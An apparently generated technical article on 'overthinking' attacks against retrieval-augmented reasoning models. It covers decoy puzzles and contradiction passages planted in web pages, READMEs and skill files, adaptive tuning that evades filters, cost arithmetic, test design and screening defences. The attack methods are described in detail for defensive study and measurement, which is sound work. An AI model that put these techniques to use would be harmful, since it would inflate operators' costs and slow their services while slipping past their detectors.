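# Defending retrieval-augmented LLM applications against injected text that inflates reasoning

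## How retrieved text can make a model reason longer

An overthinking attack, or slowdown attack, makes a language model do far more work than a question needs. The attacker plants text in a web page, document or code repository for an application to fetch and pass to the model. The user still gets a sound answer, perhaps a little late, but the model may have used ten or twenty times the usual amount of computation to produce it.

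The target is a reasoning model, a language model trained to write out its working before it answers. This working is made up of reasoning tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, gives a range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per request, depending on how hard the problem is. The number is set only as the model works, and it depends on everything in the model's input, including text that neither the user nor the developer wrote.

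A retrieval-augmented application fetches outside material, such as search results, a company's files or a wiki article, and gives it to the model with the user's question so that the model can use facts it did not learn in training. Strangers can edit much of this material. Injected text is text that an attacker has placed in a source the application will retrieve.

Attacks that inflate a program's computation are older than language models. In an algorithmic complexity attack, which Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach described in 2003, an input of ordinary size makes a program take its slowest path, for instance by making every entry in a lookup table collide with every other. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the neural version back to Sloth, a 2020 attack that forced networks into their heaviest computation. The "sponge examples"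 of 2021, inputs built to raise a network's energy use, came next, followed by attacks on today's reasoning models. The survey separates overthinking, where the model still stops normally and answers, from "unbounded drift", where it falls into a loop and may not stop. The attacks through retrieved text described here cause overthinking. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) classes the whole family as denial of service by algorithmic complexity. These attacks increase the work each request causes rather than the number of requests, so a single well-formed, harmless-looking input can pass the rate limits and size filters that stop a flood of traffic.

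### Who pays for hidden reasoning

OpenAI leaves reasoning tokens out of the response but bills them as output. Developers can request a summary of the reasoning but not the raw text, and each response comes with a usage record that gives the number of reasoning tokens. In the sample record in OpenAI's guide, 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens were reasoning tokens. Anthropic returns either a summary of Claude's reasoning or none of it, and charges the same in both cases. According to an earlier edition of Anthropic's documentation, the customer pays for the full reasoning rather than the shorter summary, so the bill can't be estimated from the visible text. A reply in the Google developer forum thread *Are the thinking tokens counted in the output price for 2.5 Flash?* quotes a similar rule for Gemini, where the price of a response is the sum of its output and thinking tokens.

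Output tokens also cost more than input tokens. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists a million tokens at $10 for input and $50 for output on GPT-6 Astra, and at $15 and $60 on o1, the older reasoning model that researchers used in many of the early experiments. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) gives $8 and $40 for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, and $2 and $10 for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. At the GPT-6.2 rates, 10,000 unnecessary reasoning tokens cost 40 cents on Astra and 10 cents on Sol. That is little for one question, but if a poisoned page adds that many tokens to each of 100,000 questions a month, the extra cost on GPT-6.2 Astra is $40,000 a month.

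Who pays for the extra reasoning depends on the pricing plan. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), who introduced the attack on retrieved text in *OVERTHINK*, pointed out that services such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek's chatbot gave users free or fixed-price access however much the model reasoned. The operator of such an application absorbs the added cost, and the user has no reason to notice it. An operator that runs an open model on its own machines is not billed per token but needs more hardware to handle the same traffic.

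Some of the cost has since moved to users. On June 1, 2026, GitHub put every plan of Copilot, its coding assistant, on usage-based billing, which charges for input, output and cached tokens at each model's rates. According to The Decoder's *GitHub Copilot switches to token-based billing in June 2026*, subscription prices stayed the same and each plan now includes monthly credits equal to its price, which is $10 for Copilot Pro. At $40 per million output tokens, a model would use up those credits in 250,000 output tokens. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents fewer output tokens as a way to get more done within a plan's usage limits, so wasted tokens would leave users able to do less.

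### Decoy tasks

Kumar and colleagues first published their attack, OverThink, in February 2025, and by September 2026 had revised the paper with newer models and new experiments. The attacker must be able to edit something the application will read, such as a web page, forum post, shared document or email, and to query the target model to test texts. The attacker does not change the user's question, the developer's instructions or the model itself.

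An attacker can tune the injected text on a different model from the one the application uses. In a test on five questions, text tuned on o1 increased reasoning on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, by a factor of 12, slightly more than the factor of 10.5 for text tuned on R1 itself. The transfer is uneven (text tuned on the smaller o1-mini increased reasoning on o1 by a factor of only 2.9), but keeping the choice of model secret still gives an operator little protection.

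The attack can only affect requests that depend on outside text, such as a request to summarise what people are posting about a company's shares, and not requests like writing a story about unicorns.

Injected text has to make the model's reasoning much longer while keeping the answer close to the one the user would have received anyway, with no trace of the injected material. The attacker needs the answer to look normal because a strange one would prompt a complaint and lead someone to check the source.

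An attacker can plant a decoy task in the source, a harmless but laborious problem on which the model spends tokens before it answers. Because the problem is harmless, it does not trip filters that look for dangerous content. Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that reasoning models work on the decoy because training has taught them to solve problems and follow instructions wherever these appear in the input, as long as nothing conflicts with their safety rules. However, models do not always do so. The revised paper includes a reasoning trace in which the model identifies the decoy as an unrelated mathematical problem, calls the request unusual, and answers from the relevant text alone.

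A problem's difficulty for humans is a poor predictor of how many reasoning tokens a model will use on it as a decoy. Kumar and colleagues gave o1, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 ten problems of each of six kinds and averaged the reasoning tokens. Sudoku puzzles took the most, at about 21,000. Markov decision processes, which are planning exercises in which one works out the long-run value of each of several states from given rewards, came second at about 14,900. Problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, which defeat most trained mathematicians, took about 8,900, and questions on quantum physics took fewer than 1,500.

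The kinds of problem that use the most tokens involve many small steps, each of which the model can check against a clear rule. In Sudoku, for example, it can check whether a digit already appears in the same row. When a check fails, the model backtracks and tries another value, and every round adds tokens. An olympiad problem may depend on one idea, and once the model has found that idea, or settled for a wrong one, it has less left to verify. The ranking is an average over three models that are now old, and it hides some differences between them, such as R1 using twice as many tokens as o1 on the olympiad problems. Still, it shows that dangerous text can look like a puzzle page rather than advanced mathematics.

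The answer usually stays correct because the decoy doesn't remove the useful facts from the source. The model works through the puzzle, then reads the rest of the source and answers the question from it. In one example, the user asks what year the first human landed on Mars. The model used 384 reasoning tokens without an attack, and 5,888 and 10,624 with two forms of injected text. All three replies correctly said that nobody has landed there. To check whether the decoy leaks into the visible answer, Kumar and colleagues score the answer's contextual correctness. An answer scores 1 if everything in it concerns the user's question, 0.5 if it mixes in material from the decoy, and 0 if it is only about the decoy.

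The two forms in that illustration differ in how much the attacker must know. A context-agnostic injection is a general template that the attacker can write without knowing the question and paste into many pages. It does not blend in, and it must explicitly tell the model to work on the decoy, because models are fairly good at recognising that a stray puzzle is unrelated to the user's question. A context-aware injection builds the decoy into a particular source, so that solving it seems to be part of answering the question. The attacker must therefore know or guess the question and write a new text for each source. In 2025 Kumar and colleagues tried having language models write these context-aware injections and reported that the results did not work.

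Results differ on whether the agnostic or the aware form does more damage. In the first version of the paper, the agnostic form multiplied o1's reasoning by 9.7 over five questions and the aware form by only 2.3, so Kumar and colleagues concluded that the low-effort, reusable attack was also the stronger one. The revised paper reports the opposite order for GPT-5, with 6.4× (about 3,600 tokens) for the agnostic form and 24.2× (about 13,600 tokens) for the aware form, and for DeepSeek-R1, with 5.8× and 12.5×. Automated tuning of the injected text raises both forms to between 11× and 28× on these two models. The newer figures deserve more weight, so a defender cannot assume that tailored injections have too little effect to be worth an attacker's trouble.

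### What a decoy costs an undefended application

The broadest test in the revised paper covers nine models and uses the context-agnostic form. Two of its datasets, FreshQA and SQuAD, test ordinary question answering. FreshQA pairs short factual questions with whole Wikipedia articles of several thousand tokens, while SQuAD pairs them with single passages of just over a hundred tokens. The table gives average reasoning tokens without and with injected text, and the amplification (the second number divided by the first).

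| Model | FreshQA, reasoning tokens | FreshQA, accuracy | SQuAD, reasoning tokens | SQuAD, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 570 → 7,150 (13×) | 91% → 95% | 160 → 7,440 (46×) | 100% → 100% |
| GPT-5 | 560 → 3,610 (6×) | 84% → 80% | 150 → 2,940 (20×) | 100% → 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 450 → 5,820 (13×) | 76% → 72% | 160 → 6,120 (39×) | 97% → 97% |
| Claude 3.7 | 340 → 1,710 (5×) | 78% → 83% | 140 → 2,870 (20×) | 97% → 98% |

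The often-quoted 46× increase for o1 depends on how little reasoning the model needed without the attack. The attack added almost the same number of tokens on both datasets, a little over 7,000, but the ratio is three times as high on SQuAD because o1 needed so little reasoning there to begin with. At o1's price, the reasoning for a SQuAD question went from about one cent to about 45 cents. A decoy therefore adds a roughly fixed amount to the cost of each question, and the ratios are highest for applications that answer easy questions from short texts.

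Among the other models, Grok used the most tokens under attack, between 10,000 and 12,000 on every dataset. Mistral's reasoning model had the smallest ratios on these two datasets, at 3× and 13×. Contextual correctness stayed at 100% for all four models in the table, so the attack would be almost undetectable in an ordinary log of questions and answers.

The third dataset, MuSR, requires reasoning over a story to work out, for example, who committed a murder, where a character will look for an object, or how to divide people among tasks. Models already reason longer about such questions, and the ratios are lower, from 6× to 10× for o1 and from 5× to 7× for GPT-5. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning at most doubled, to 600 or 700 tokens, which is too few for it to have worked through the kind of decoy that took it thousands of tokens elsewhere. The claim that answers stay correct is also weaker on this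 dataset. On the murder mysteries, Claude 3.7 fell from 80% to 66% and o3-mini from 60% to 50%, while some other combinations of model and task improved by similar amounts. Much of that may be noise, but developers whose applications do harder work than looking up facts should not assume that an attack will leave accuracy unchanged.

Images can also carry decoys. Kumar and colleagues made 15 plain images of everyday objects and 15 with distracting tasks drawn into them, then asked models simple questions about the objects. The distracting tasks increased reasoning 1.5-fold on Claude Sonnet 5, 2.2-fold on GPT-5 and 2.7-fold on Kimi K2.6. With so few images, these results are only preliminary.

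### Coding agents

A coding agent is a program that lets a model read files, write code and run it, often for many steps without human intervention. It reads a lot of text that its user did not write. Kumar and colleagues planted decoys in three places: the README file that describes a project, the source code, and skill files, which are instructions an agent loads for a particular kind of task. The tasks were small Python programs, such as a blackjack game, with 30 clean and 30 poisoned samples for each location. The table shows average reasoning tokens.

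| Agent and model | No injected text | README | Source code | Skill file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 186 | 729 (3.9×) | 752 (4.0×) | 795 (4.3×) |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 225 | 319 (1.4×) | 253 (1.1×) | 622 (2.8×) |
| OpenCode, Kimi K2.6 | 722 | 8,716 (12.1×) | 7,269 (10.1×) | 9,175 (12.7×) |

The revised paper gives two values for its headline maximum for coding agents, 17× in the abstract and 12.7× in the body. The token counts support 12.7× (9,175 divided by 722), so that is the figure to use. The text also gives 4.0× for Codex with a skill file, but the counts yield 4.3×.

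Skill files did the most harm in all three agents, which fits their purpose, since agents load them to follow them. Every program passed its unit tests, with or without injected text.

Reasoning tokens account for only a small part of the increase in Codex's and Claude Code's output. With a poisoned skill file, Codex's other output rose from 2,657 tokens to 9,929, and Claude Code's from 2,495 to 10,545. The agents were writing extra files, such as scripts to solve the planted problem, and the vendor bills those tokens at the same rate as reasoning tokens. Kumar and colleagues call Claude Code the more robust agent because of its reasoning ratios, but when the decoy was in a skill file, its total output grew about as much as Codex's, by some 8,000 tokens per job. In OpenCode, nearly all of the growth was in hidden reasoning, with only a few hundred tokens of additional output.

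### Contradiction passages

*CODE* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, January 2026) lengthens the model's reasoning without using a decoy to give it a second task. The attack plants a contradiction passage, a relevant-looking text whose claims cannot all be true, so the model keeps trying to reconcile them. The passage states how many of its own statements are true, but not which ones, and then supplies evidence that supports a different number. Each part is plausible on its own. The figures differ as they might between honest sources, because one source uses a narrower definition than another or covers a different period.

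A careful reader would notice that the passage contradicts itself and move on. Reasoning models have learned to check their work, but checking does not resolve the contradiction. The model tries one reading, finds that it conflicts with part of the passage, then tries another and finds a conflict there too. It eventually stops and answers.

The attacker in this design can add a few documents to the collection the application searches and can send the application questions, but cannot see the model's internals or the developer's instructions. Zhang and colleagues chose 200 questions from each of the datasets HotpotQA and MuSiQue that require facts from several documents and some arithmetic. They planted one poisoned document per question, and the retriever, which picks documents for the model to read, selected it every time.

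| Model | HotpotQA, reasoning tokens | HotpotQA, accuracy | MuSiQue, reasoning tokens | MuSiQue, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 383 → 7,996 (20.79×) | 50% → 75% | 638 → 8,721 (13.67×) | 35% → 69% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1,549 → 10,721 (6.92×) | 57% → 72% | 2,274 → 12,525 (5.51×) | 42% → 70% |
| Qwen-Plus | 2,252 → 55,665 (24.72×) | 54% → 78% | 3,270 → 70,575 (21.58×) | 39% → 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 941 → 9,795 (10.41×) | 50% → 62% | 1,276 → 10,275 (8.05×) | 41% → 56% |
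| GPT-5.1 | 447 → 3,376 (7.55×) | 72% → 81% | 970 → 5,164 (5.32×) | 51% → 70% |

Across the five commercial models, the amplification ranges from 5.3× to 24.7×. Most of it comes from the contradiction itself. Zhang and colleagues also rewrote the passages in styles that encourage more checking, which added a smaller increase on most models. In a separate trial on DeepSeek-V3.2, passages with three conflicting statements raised the average from about 1,500 tokens to 7,400, and a fourth statement raised it to 8,500.

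Accuracy rose in all ten comparisons, which is unexpected for an attack, though Zhang and colleagues report only that it did not fall. The likely explanation is that one of the conflicting figures in their passages is tied to a reference claim, apparently the correct answer, so the poisoned document supplied a fact that the clean documents often lacked. An attacker who did not know the answer, or left it out, might well cause more wrong answers, so these results are weaker evidence that the attack is stealthy than they appear. They do show that monitoring answer quality can miss the attack completely and may even make the poisoned source look valuable.

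Zhang and colleagues achieved a perfect retrieval rate, but they tailored each passage to one known question, made sure it would rank well for that question, and used a single retriever. These conditions are a fair model of a shared company wiki or a help forum, where an insider or a registered user can add a page and guess what people will ask. They are weak evidence about open web search, where a new page competes with established ones. Kumar and colleagues did not test retrieval, because they inserted their decoys into articles that the dataset already links to each question. Both sets of figures therefore measure what happens once the text has reached the model, not how often an attacker would get it there.

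### An extra task and an unresolvable conflict

Both methods lengthen the reasoning while the answer looks normal. A context-agnostic decoy is unrelated to the question and contains an instruction, so software that checks retrieved text for relevance, or for commands aimed at the model, has a chance of detecting it. The application loses nothing by deleting the decoy. A contradiction passage is harder to filter out because it is about exactly what the user asked, it contains no instructions or puzzles, and much of it may be true. Rejecting every source that contradicts itself would also remove a good deal of honest writing on disputed figures.

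The two attacks also differ in how the reasoning ends. A decoy task has a solution, so it adds roughly the number of tokens needed to solve it, or very few if the model identifies it as irrelevant and skips it. A contradiction has no solution, so the number of tokens depends on how long a given model continues before it produces an answer. That may be why token counts varied so much between models in the second experiment, with GPT-5.1 stopping after about 3,400 tokens on HotpotQA and Qwen-Plus after more than 55,000. DeepSeek-R1 appears in both papers and used about twice as many tokens on contradictions (8,000 to 8,700) as on context-agnostic decoys in FreshQA and SQuAD (3,200 to 4,500), although the questions differed and the model release may have differed too. Unlike defences that read the text, a limit on reasoning tokens applies to both attacks in the same way.

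Context-aware decoys fall in between. They still give the model a task, which a suspicious reader could spot, but the attacker has tied that task to facts needed for the answer, so removing it may also remove some of those facts.

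## Measuring the exposure

The cost of an attack depends on how long the application's sources are, how hard its users' questions are, which model answers them, and how often text from strangers reaches that model, so an operator cannot take it directly from published amplification figures. Ordinary logs provide most of this information, and a test costing a few hundred dollars provides the rest. The measurement should come before the choice of a defence, because without a baseline the operator can't tell whether the defence worked or how it affected normal traffic.

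### What to log

A useful log entry for each request records the model version, the effort setting (how much the model should reason), the number of input, reasoning and total output tokens, the response time, and whether the response finished. It also lists every document the application retrieved, with a version number or a fingerprint of the text, because someone may edit a document between requests. The operator can use this list to trace a rise in reasoning tokens to a document.

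The token counts come from each response's usage record. OpenAI puts the reasoning count under `output_tokens_details`, and Anthropic puts it there too, in a field called `thinking_tokens`. When an application streams Claude's reply, this breakdown arrives only near the end, so an application that closes the connection early never receives it.

The output total already includes the reasoning count, so adding the two would count the reasoning twice. Software that translates between providers' formats may drop the reasoning count. In the Google forum thread *No access to reasoning_tokens via Gemini API's OpenAI compatible layer*, a user posted a record with 15 input tokens, 18 output tokens and a total of 175. The missing 142 were presumably reasoning. Google may have fixed this since, but comparing the total with the sum of input and output tokens is an easy way to check any logging set-up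 for missing counts.

OpenAI can also charge for a response that reaches its token limit before the model writes any visible answer. A log that keeps only finished answers therefore leaves out some of the most expensive requests.

### From tokens to money

With prices per million tokens, the cost of one request is

(input price × input tokens + output price × (reasoning tokens + answer tokens)) / 1,000,000.

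The table applies the GPT-6.2 Astra prices of $8 for input and $40 for output to the token counts that Kumar and colleagues measured on o1 with 100 questions from each dataset. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same prices for the model of that name. Newer models will use different numbers of tokens, so the amounts illustrate the calculation and are not a forecast.

| | FreshQA, clean | FreshQA, poisoned | SQuAD, clean | SQuAD, poisoned |
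|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 7,265 | 7,603 | 155 | 493 |
| Reasoning tokens | 565 | 7,146 | 162 | 7,435 |
| Answer tokens | 73 | 68 | 32 | 44 |
| Cost per request | 8.4 cents | 34.9 cents | 0.9 cents | 30.3 cents |

On FreshQA, reasoning grows 12.6-fold but the cost of a request grows only 4.2-fold, because the long Wikipedia articles account for most of the cost of a clean request. On SQuAD, where the passages are short, the cost grows 34-fold. The added cost per poisoned request is nearly the same in both cases, at 27 and 29 cents.

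Discounts on repeated input make the ratio worse. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists a price of $0.40 per million tokens for input that Astra has recently processed and cached. If all the FreshQA input came from the cache, a clean request would cost 2.8 cents and a poisoned one 29 cents, about ten times as much. Few applications can cache everything they retrieve, but extra reasoning raises costs by a larger proportion for an operator who has already cut input costs.

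Storing token counts is better than storing dollar amounts because prices change often. Fable 5.2 cost a fifth less than Fable 5.1 when it came out on November 9, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026).

### Two ways to average amplification

Two natural ways to average amplification over a set of questions can give very different results. Zhang and colleagues report both. For DeepSeek-V3.2 on HotpotQA, dividing average reasoning under attack by average reasoning without it gave a ratio of means of 6.9×. Averaging the per-question ratios gave 20.7×.

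The gap comes from questions that need little reasoning. Suppose an attack raises the token count from 100 to 5,000 on one question and from 3,000 to 11,000 on another. The ratios are 50 and 3.7, which average about 27, but the total rises from 3,100 to 16,000, a ratio of only 5.2. The mean of ratios counts every question equally, so one very easy question can dominate it. The ratio of means weights each question by its clean token count.

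The ratio of means is the right measure for estimating a bill, because the bill depends on the total number of tokens. The individual ratios show how much a typical request grows. In the DeepSeek-V3.2 experiment, 63.5% of questions went above 10×, so the median ratio was higher than the 6.9× ratio of means. It makes sense to report the ratio of means, the median of the individual ratios, and the average number of tokens added.

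The number of added tokens is also the only usable measure when the clean count is zero, because the ratio is then undefined. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that Claude may skip reasoning on a simple request, which would produce a count of zero. Gu and colleagues recommend reporting the absolute change in these cases instead of substituting a small number for the zero. They also advise printing any very small denominator next to the ratio, so that readers can see why the ratio is so large.

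### Averaging over all traffic

Most requests will not retrieve poisoned text. Let p be the share that do, R the average number of reasoning tokens in a clean request, and A the amplification, or the factor by which poisoned text multiplies R. The average across all traffic is then (1 − p) × R + p × A × R, which simplifies to R × (1 + p(A − 1)). Poisoned text therefore multiplies average reasoning tokens per request by 1 + p(A − 1).

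For o1 on FreshQA, A is 7,146 / 565, or 12.6. If 1% of requests retrieve poisoned text, the multiplier is 1 + 0.01 × 11.6, so the average reasoning cost rises by about 12%. If 10% do, the cost more than doubles. This calculation requires A to be the ratio of means. For the DeepSeek-V3.2 experiment, 1% poisoned traffic would raise reasoning by 5.9%, but the mean of ratios would wrongly give 19.7%.

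Gu and colleagues use a formula of the same form for delay, with the attacked stage's share of the total response time in place of p. The formula also applies to cost, with reasoning's share of the bill in place of p. Reasoning makes up 27% of the clean FreshQA bill, so a 12.6-fold increase in reasoning multiplies the cost of a request by about 1 + 0.27 × 11.6, or 4.1. The slightly longer input raises this to the 4.2 in the table. If 1% of all requests are poisoned, the bill rises by about 3% for FreshQA and 33% for SQuAD.

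The multiplier assumes that poisoned requests would otherwise have used an average number of tokens. An attacker may well choose a page that answers popular, easy questions. In that case, it is safer to multiply p by the tokens added per poisoned request (about 6,600 on FreshQA) and add the result to R.

The value of p is the hardest input to find. The experiments on o1 and DeepSeek do not supply it, because the poisoned text reached the model every time. Retrieval logs can at least bound it. An operator can list the documents that outsiders can edit and count what share of requests retrieves each one. If 4% of requests retrieve a particular public wiki page, one edit to that page can raise p to 4%. New pages are harder to predict, but the operator can add test documents to a copy of the collection and see how often the application selects them.

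### Accuracy, delay and the price of a defence

Token counts are not enough to judge a defence, since deleting all the retrieved text would lower them. The test also needs to measure answer accuracy. Kumar and colleagues did this by having a language model compare each answer with a list of known facts, then reviewing the results by hand. Contextual correctness, or whether an answer addresses the question, is a separate measure, since a relevant answer can still be wrong.

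Average response time hides much of the delay. With 1% of traffic poisoned, the median request is as fast as before, while the slowest requests may take several times longer. Gu and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the 50th, 95th and 99th percentiles, with and without the attack. Operators who host the model themselves should also time clean requests that share machines with poisoned ones, because the clean requests may wait longer in the queue. Token counts can't replace these timings, because memory traffic and batching also affect speed.

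Every defence also affects clean traffic, which is normally nearly all of the traffic. The test therefore needs to cover both clean and poisoned text, each with and without the defence. Zhang and colleagues tried four defences on five models but reported amplification and accuracy for the poisoned text only. Their results show how much each defence reduced the attack, but not whether it would have harmed ordinary answers.

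On expected cost alone, a defence that blocks every attack pays for itself if its net cost per request is below p times the extra cost of a poisoned request. In the FreshQA example, that limit is about 0.27 cents when p is 1%. Having the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol read each article first would cost about 1.5 cents at $2 per million input tokens, so it would break even only if p were about 5.5%. The net cost may be much lower, or even negative, if Sol passes Astra a short extract, since having Astra read the whole article costs 5.8 cents. The calculation leaves out losses from slow or unavailable service, which will matter more than the bill for some operators.

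### What normal reasoning looks like

To recognise an abnormal request, the operator needs the whole distribution of clean token counts. On FreshQA, o1's clean reasoning averaged 565 tokens, with a standard deviation of 558. A normal distribution with these values would put about 16% of requests below zero tokens, which is impossible. The actual distribution is probably skewed, with many low counts and a few high ones.

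A common choice for such data is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the count follows a bell curve. If the count has mean m and standard deviation s, its logarithm has variance ln(1 + s²/m²) and mean ln(m) minus half that variance. The FreshQA figures give a variance of 0.68, hence a log standard deviation of about 0.83 and a log mean of about 6.00. The median is then about 400 tokens and the 99th percentile about 2,700. Roughly one clean request in 4,000 would reach 7,146 tokens, the average under attack.

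Clean and poisoned requests are harder to tell apart on other models. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 546 tokens on clean FreshQA questions, with a standard deviation of 664, and 3,187 tokens under attack. The same calculation puts R1's clean 99th percentile at about 3,200 tokens. An average poisoned request to R1 would therefore use about as many tokens as the most demanding 1% of clean ones, so an operator setting a limit from the baseline could not identify it from its token count alone.

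The lognormal fit also explains much of the difference between the two averages of amplification. If an attack adds the same number of tokens to every question, the mean of ratios exceeds 1 by (1 + s²/m²) times as much as the ratio of means does. For o1 on FreshQA, a ratio of means of 12.6× would correspond to a mean of ratios of about 24×, for the same attack and the same bill.

All of this assumes a particular distribution, which the published averages cannot confirm because many distributions share the same mean and standard deviation. An operator can check the assumption by plotting the logarithms of the logged counts and comparing the fitted 99th percentile with the observed one. The fit may fail for several reasons. An application that handles both quick lookups and long analyses has two overlapping distributions, so each kind of request is better fitted separately. Requests on which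 the model skipped reasoning have no logarithm and need their own count. Existing token limits cut off the upper tail. With many thousands of logged requests, the observed percentiles are a better guide than any fitted curve.

The logs may also already contain attacks. A baseline from a frozen, reviewed copy of the documents avoids that problem, and comparing it with live traffic may reveal an attack in progress.

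### Designing the test

The basic unit is a matched pair of runs that use the same question, one with clean documents and the other with poisoned versions of them. Everything else should stay the same, including the model version, the effort setting and the token limit. Each run should start a new conversation, because some of OpenAI's recent models carry reasoning over from earlier turns by default. Alternating clean and poisoned requests keeps a period of heavy load at the provider from affecting only one of the two conditions.

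A model may use quite different numbers of tokens on the same input from one run to the next, so each pair needs several runs. These repeats measure the noise within one question, and Gu and colleagues warn against treating them as independent samples. A hundred questions with five runs each are still a hundred observations, so the operator should average the runs for each question first and then work with those averages. Averaging also steadies the individual ratios, which can rise sharply when a single clean run is unusually short.

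The pairs should cover context-agnostic decoys, decoys written to fit a particular source, and contradiction passages, since a defence may stop one and miss another. If the test includes retrieval, the operator should calculate amplification only from requests in which the application selected the poisoned document, and record the selection rate separately. Otherwise, failed attempts reduce the multiplier twice, once through A and again through p.

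Some published results are less certain than they look because the samples were small. Kumar and colleagues first tested filtering and paraphrasing on five FreshQA questions, partly to limit costs. Without an attack, reasoning averaged 751 tokens on these five questions (95% interval roughly 240 to 1,260), a third more than the 565 tokens on a hundred questions. Reasoning under attack was almost the same in both samples, but amplification was 9.7× in the small sample and 12.6× in the large one because the clean averages differed.

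Even a perfect score on five questions is weak evidence. If a defence stops five attacks out of five, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level. If it stops a hundred out of a hundred, the upper bound falls to 3%. Testing a hundred FreshQA pairs with five runs each would cost about $220 at the prices above, so few operators have a financial reason to test fewer.

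### Questions the model already knows

A filter that removes too much should make answers worse, but a test won't show this if the model already knows the answers from training. In the five-question filtering test, the average input fell from 7,899 tokens to about 230 or fewer, and o1 still answered every question correctly. The filter may have kept the right sentences, but Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that o1 may not have needed them. They deliberately chose questions whose answers seldom change, and a model is most likely to have memorised facts of that kind.

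To rule this out, the operator can ask every question without any documents and exclude those the model answers correctly. Questions about internal company records or very recent events work even better. The poisoned documents should not supply the missing answer, as the contradiction passages apparently did in the experiments on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, because that would inflate the measured accuracy.

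### Attacks that adapt

A defence that stops older decoys may fail against an attacker who knows about the defence. Operators can test for this with a tuning method described by Kumar and colleagues. A language model writes several variants of the injected text. The method runs each variant on the target model, scores it by the logarithm of its amplification, and discards it if it changes the answer. The best variants then serve as examples for the next round. On o1, this raised the context-agnostic attack's amplification from 9.7× to 18.1×, but amplification reached only 1.47× when the search started without a hand-written decoy.

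For an adaptive test, the program should run each variant through the defence before scoring it, so that the search favours text that survives. The operator should then measure the winning texts on questions not used in the search, and state how many attempts the search was allowed, because a defence that withstands twenty attempts may fail within two thousand. Adaptive attacks have beaten defences in other fields. Gu and colleagues list twelve input-cleaning methods meant to protect a system that forwards some of its work to the cloud, and attacks designed to get past them defeated all twelve.

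## Screening retrieved text before the model reads it

A screen examines retrieved text and determines how much of it reaches the reasoning model. Removing a decoy task prevents the extra reasoning and the higher bill it would cause, but the model will answer wrongly if the screen also removes a sentence that the answer depended on. Screens range from a similarity score that takes almost no compute to a second language model that reads every document in full.

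### Relevance scores

The screen that adds the least computation uses software that most retrieval-augmented applications already run. The software splits each document into chunks of a few hundred tokens and converts each chunk and the user's question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then gives the model only the chunks whose numbers are closest to the question's. Kumar and colleagues propose this as a defence against decoys, but the filter they tested was a language model.

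Scoring chunks should help most with context-agnostic decoys in long documents. The decoy in the FreshQA experiments added about 340 tokens to articles of more than 7,000, so it would often fill its own chunk, and a chunk about Markov decision processes has little in common with a question about Mars. Short sources give the application fewer chunks to choose from. A SQuAD passage has about 118 tokens, and the same decoy makes it nearly four times as long. If the facts and the decoy end up in one chunk, the application has to take both or neither. The operator of a collection of short entries could at least set an alert for any entry that suddenly grows to several times its old length.

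An attacker can also write text that scores well, because the score reflects only what a passage is about. When Zhang and colleagues build their contradiction passages, they keep the names and phrasing of the expected question, and they discard or rewrite any draft whose similarity to it is too low. In *DenialRAG*, an attack that plants wrong answers, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) simply put the target question at the top of the poisoned passage. An attacker could also put the question above a Sudoku.

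### General detectors

Operators can also buy or download detectors for prompt injection, which means planting text that a model treats as an instruction. Many are small classifiers that cost little to run. *From Shield to Target* (2026), a study of attacks on such safety components, describes detectors based on the small language model DeBERTa as a common filter in production systems.

In their revised paper, Kumar and colleagues report that none of the three off-the-shelf products they tested flagged any of the decoys. The products were Lakera's commercial detector, GA Guard from General Analysis, and Llama Guard, Meta's content-safety classifier.

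Llama Guard's result is unsurprising, because it sorts text into categories of harmful content such as violence and weapons, and a Sudoku belongs in none of them. The other two products are designed to detect attempts to manipulate a model, and a context-agnostic decoy contains an explicit instruction they could have flagged, which is to solve a problem first. The likely explanation is that their developers trained them on attacks that try to make a model reveal secrets, break the developer's rules or take some harmful action. An instruction to solve a puzzle and then answer the user correctly is very different from those attacks.

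*ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector designed to catch text that wastes a model's reasoning. It flags a text if it fails either of two checks. The first measures perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts the wording, and catches gibberish. In the second, GPT-4o judges whether the text is meant to exhaust a model's reasoning. The detector caught every prompt from two older attacks, but only 10% of the context-agnostic decoys from OverThink and 0.2% of the short puzzles generated by ReasoningBomb's own attack. It raised no false alarms on 100 factual questions and 30 competition mathematics problems. However, the perplexity threshold was set to the highest value found among those same factual questions, so that check could not have flagged them.

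GPT-4o's instructions help explain the low detection rate. They list unsolvable constraints, infinite loops and gibberish as malicious, and mathematics problems, coding challenges and puzzles as normal. That is sensible for the user-typed text this detector was built to judge, since people do ask models to solve puzzles. A puzzle in the middle of an article about spaceflight is more suspicious, but GPT-4o was given only the text, not its source. The 10% rate is therefore a poor guide to how well a detector that also had this information could perform. A detector with a 10% rate would reduce the share of poisoned requests from 1% to 0.9%.

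### Tasks that do not belong

For retrieved text, a more useful test is whether the passage contains a task for the reader that is unrelated to its subject. A screening model can judge this from the passage and the title of its source, and reply in one word. It should flag an unfinished Sudoku in an encyclopedia article on Mars, for example, or a request for the long-run values of three abstract states in a README for a blackjack game. Instructions alone are not grounds for rejecting a passage, because recipes, manuals and textbooks are full of them, and the skill files that coding agents load are almost entirely instructions.

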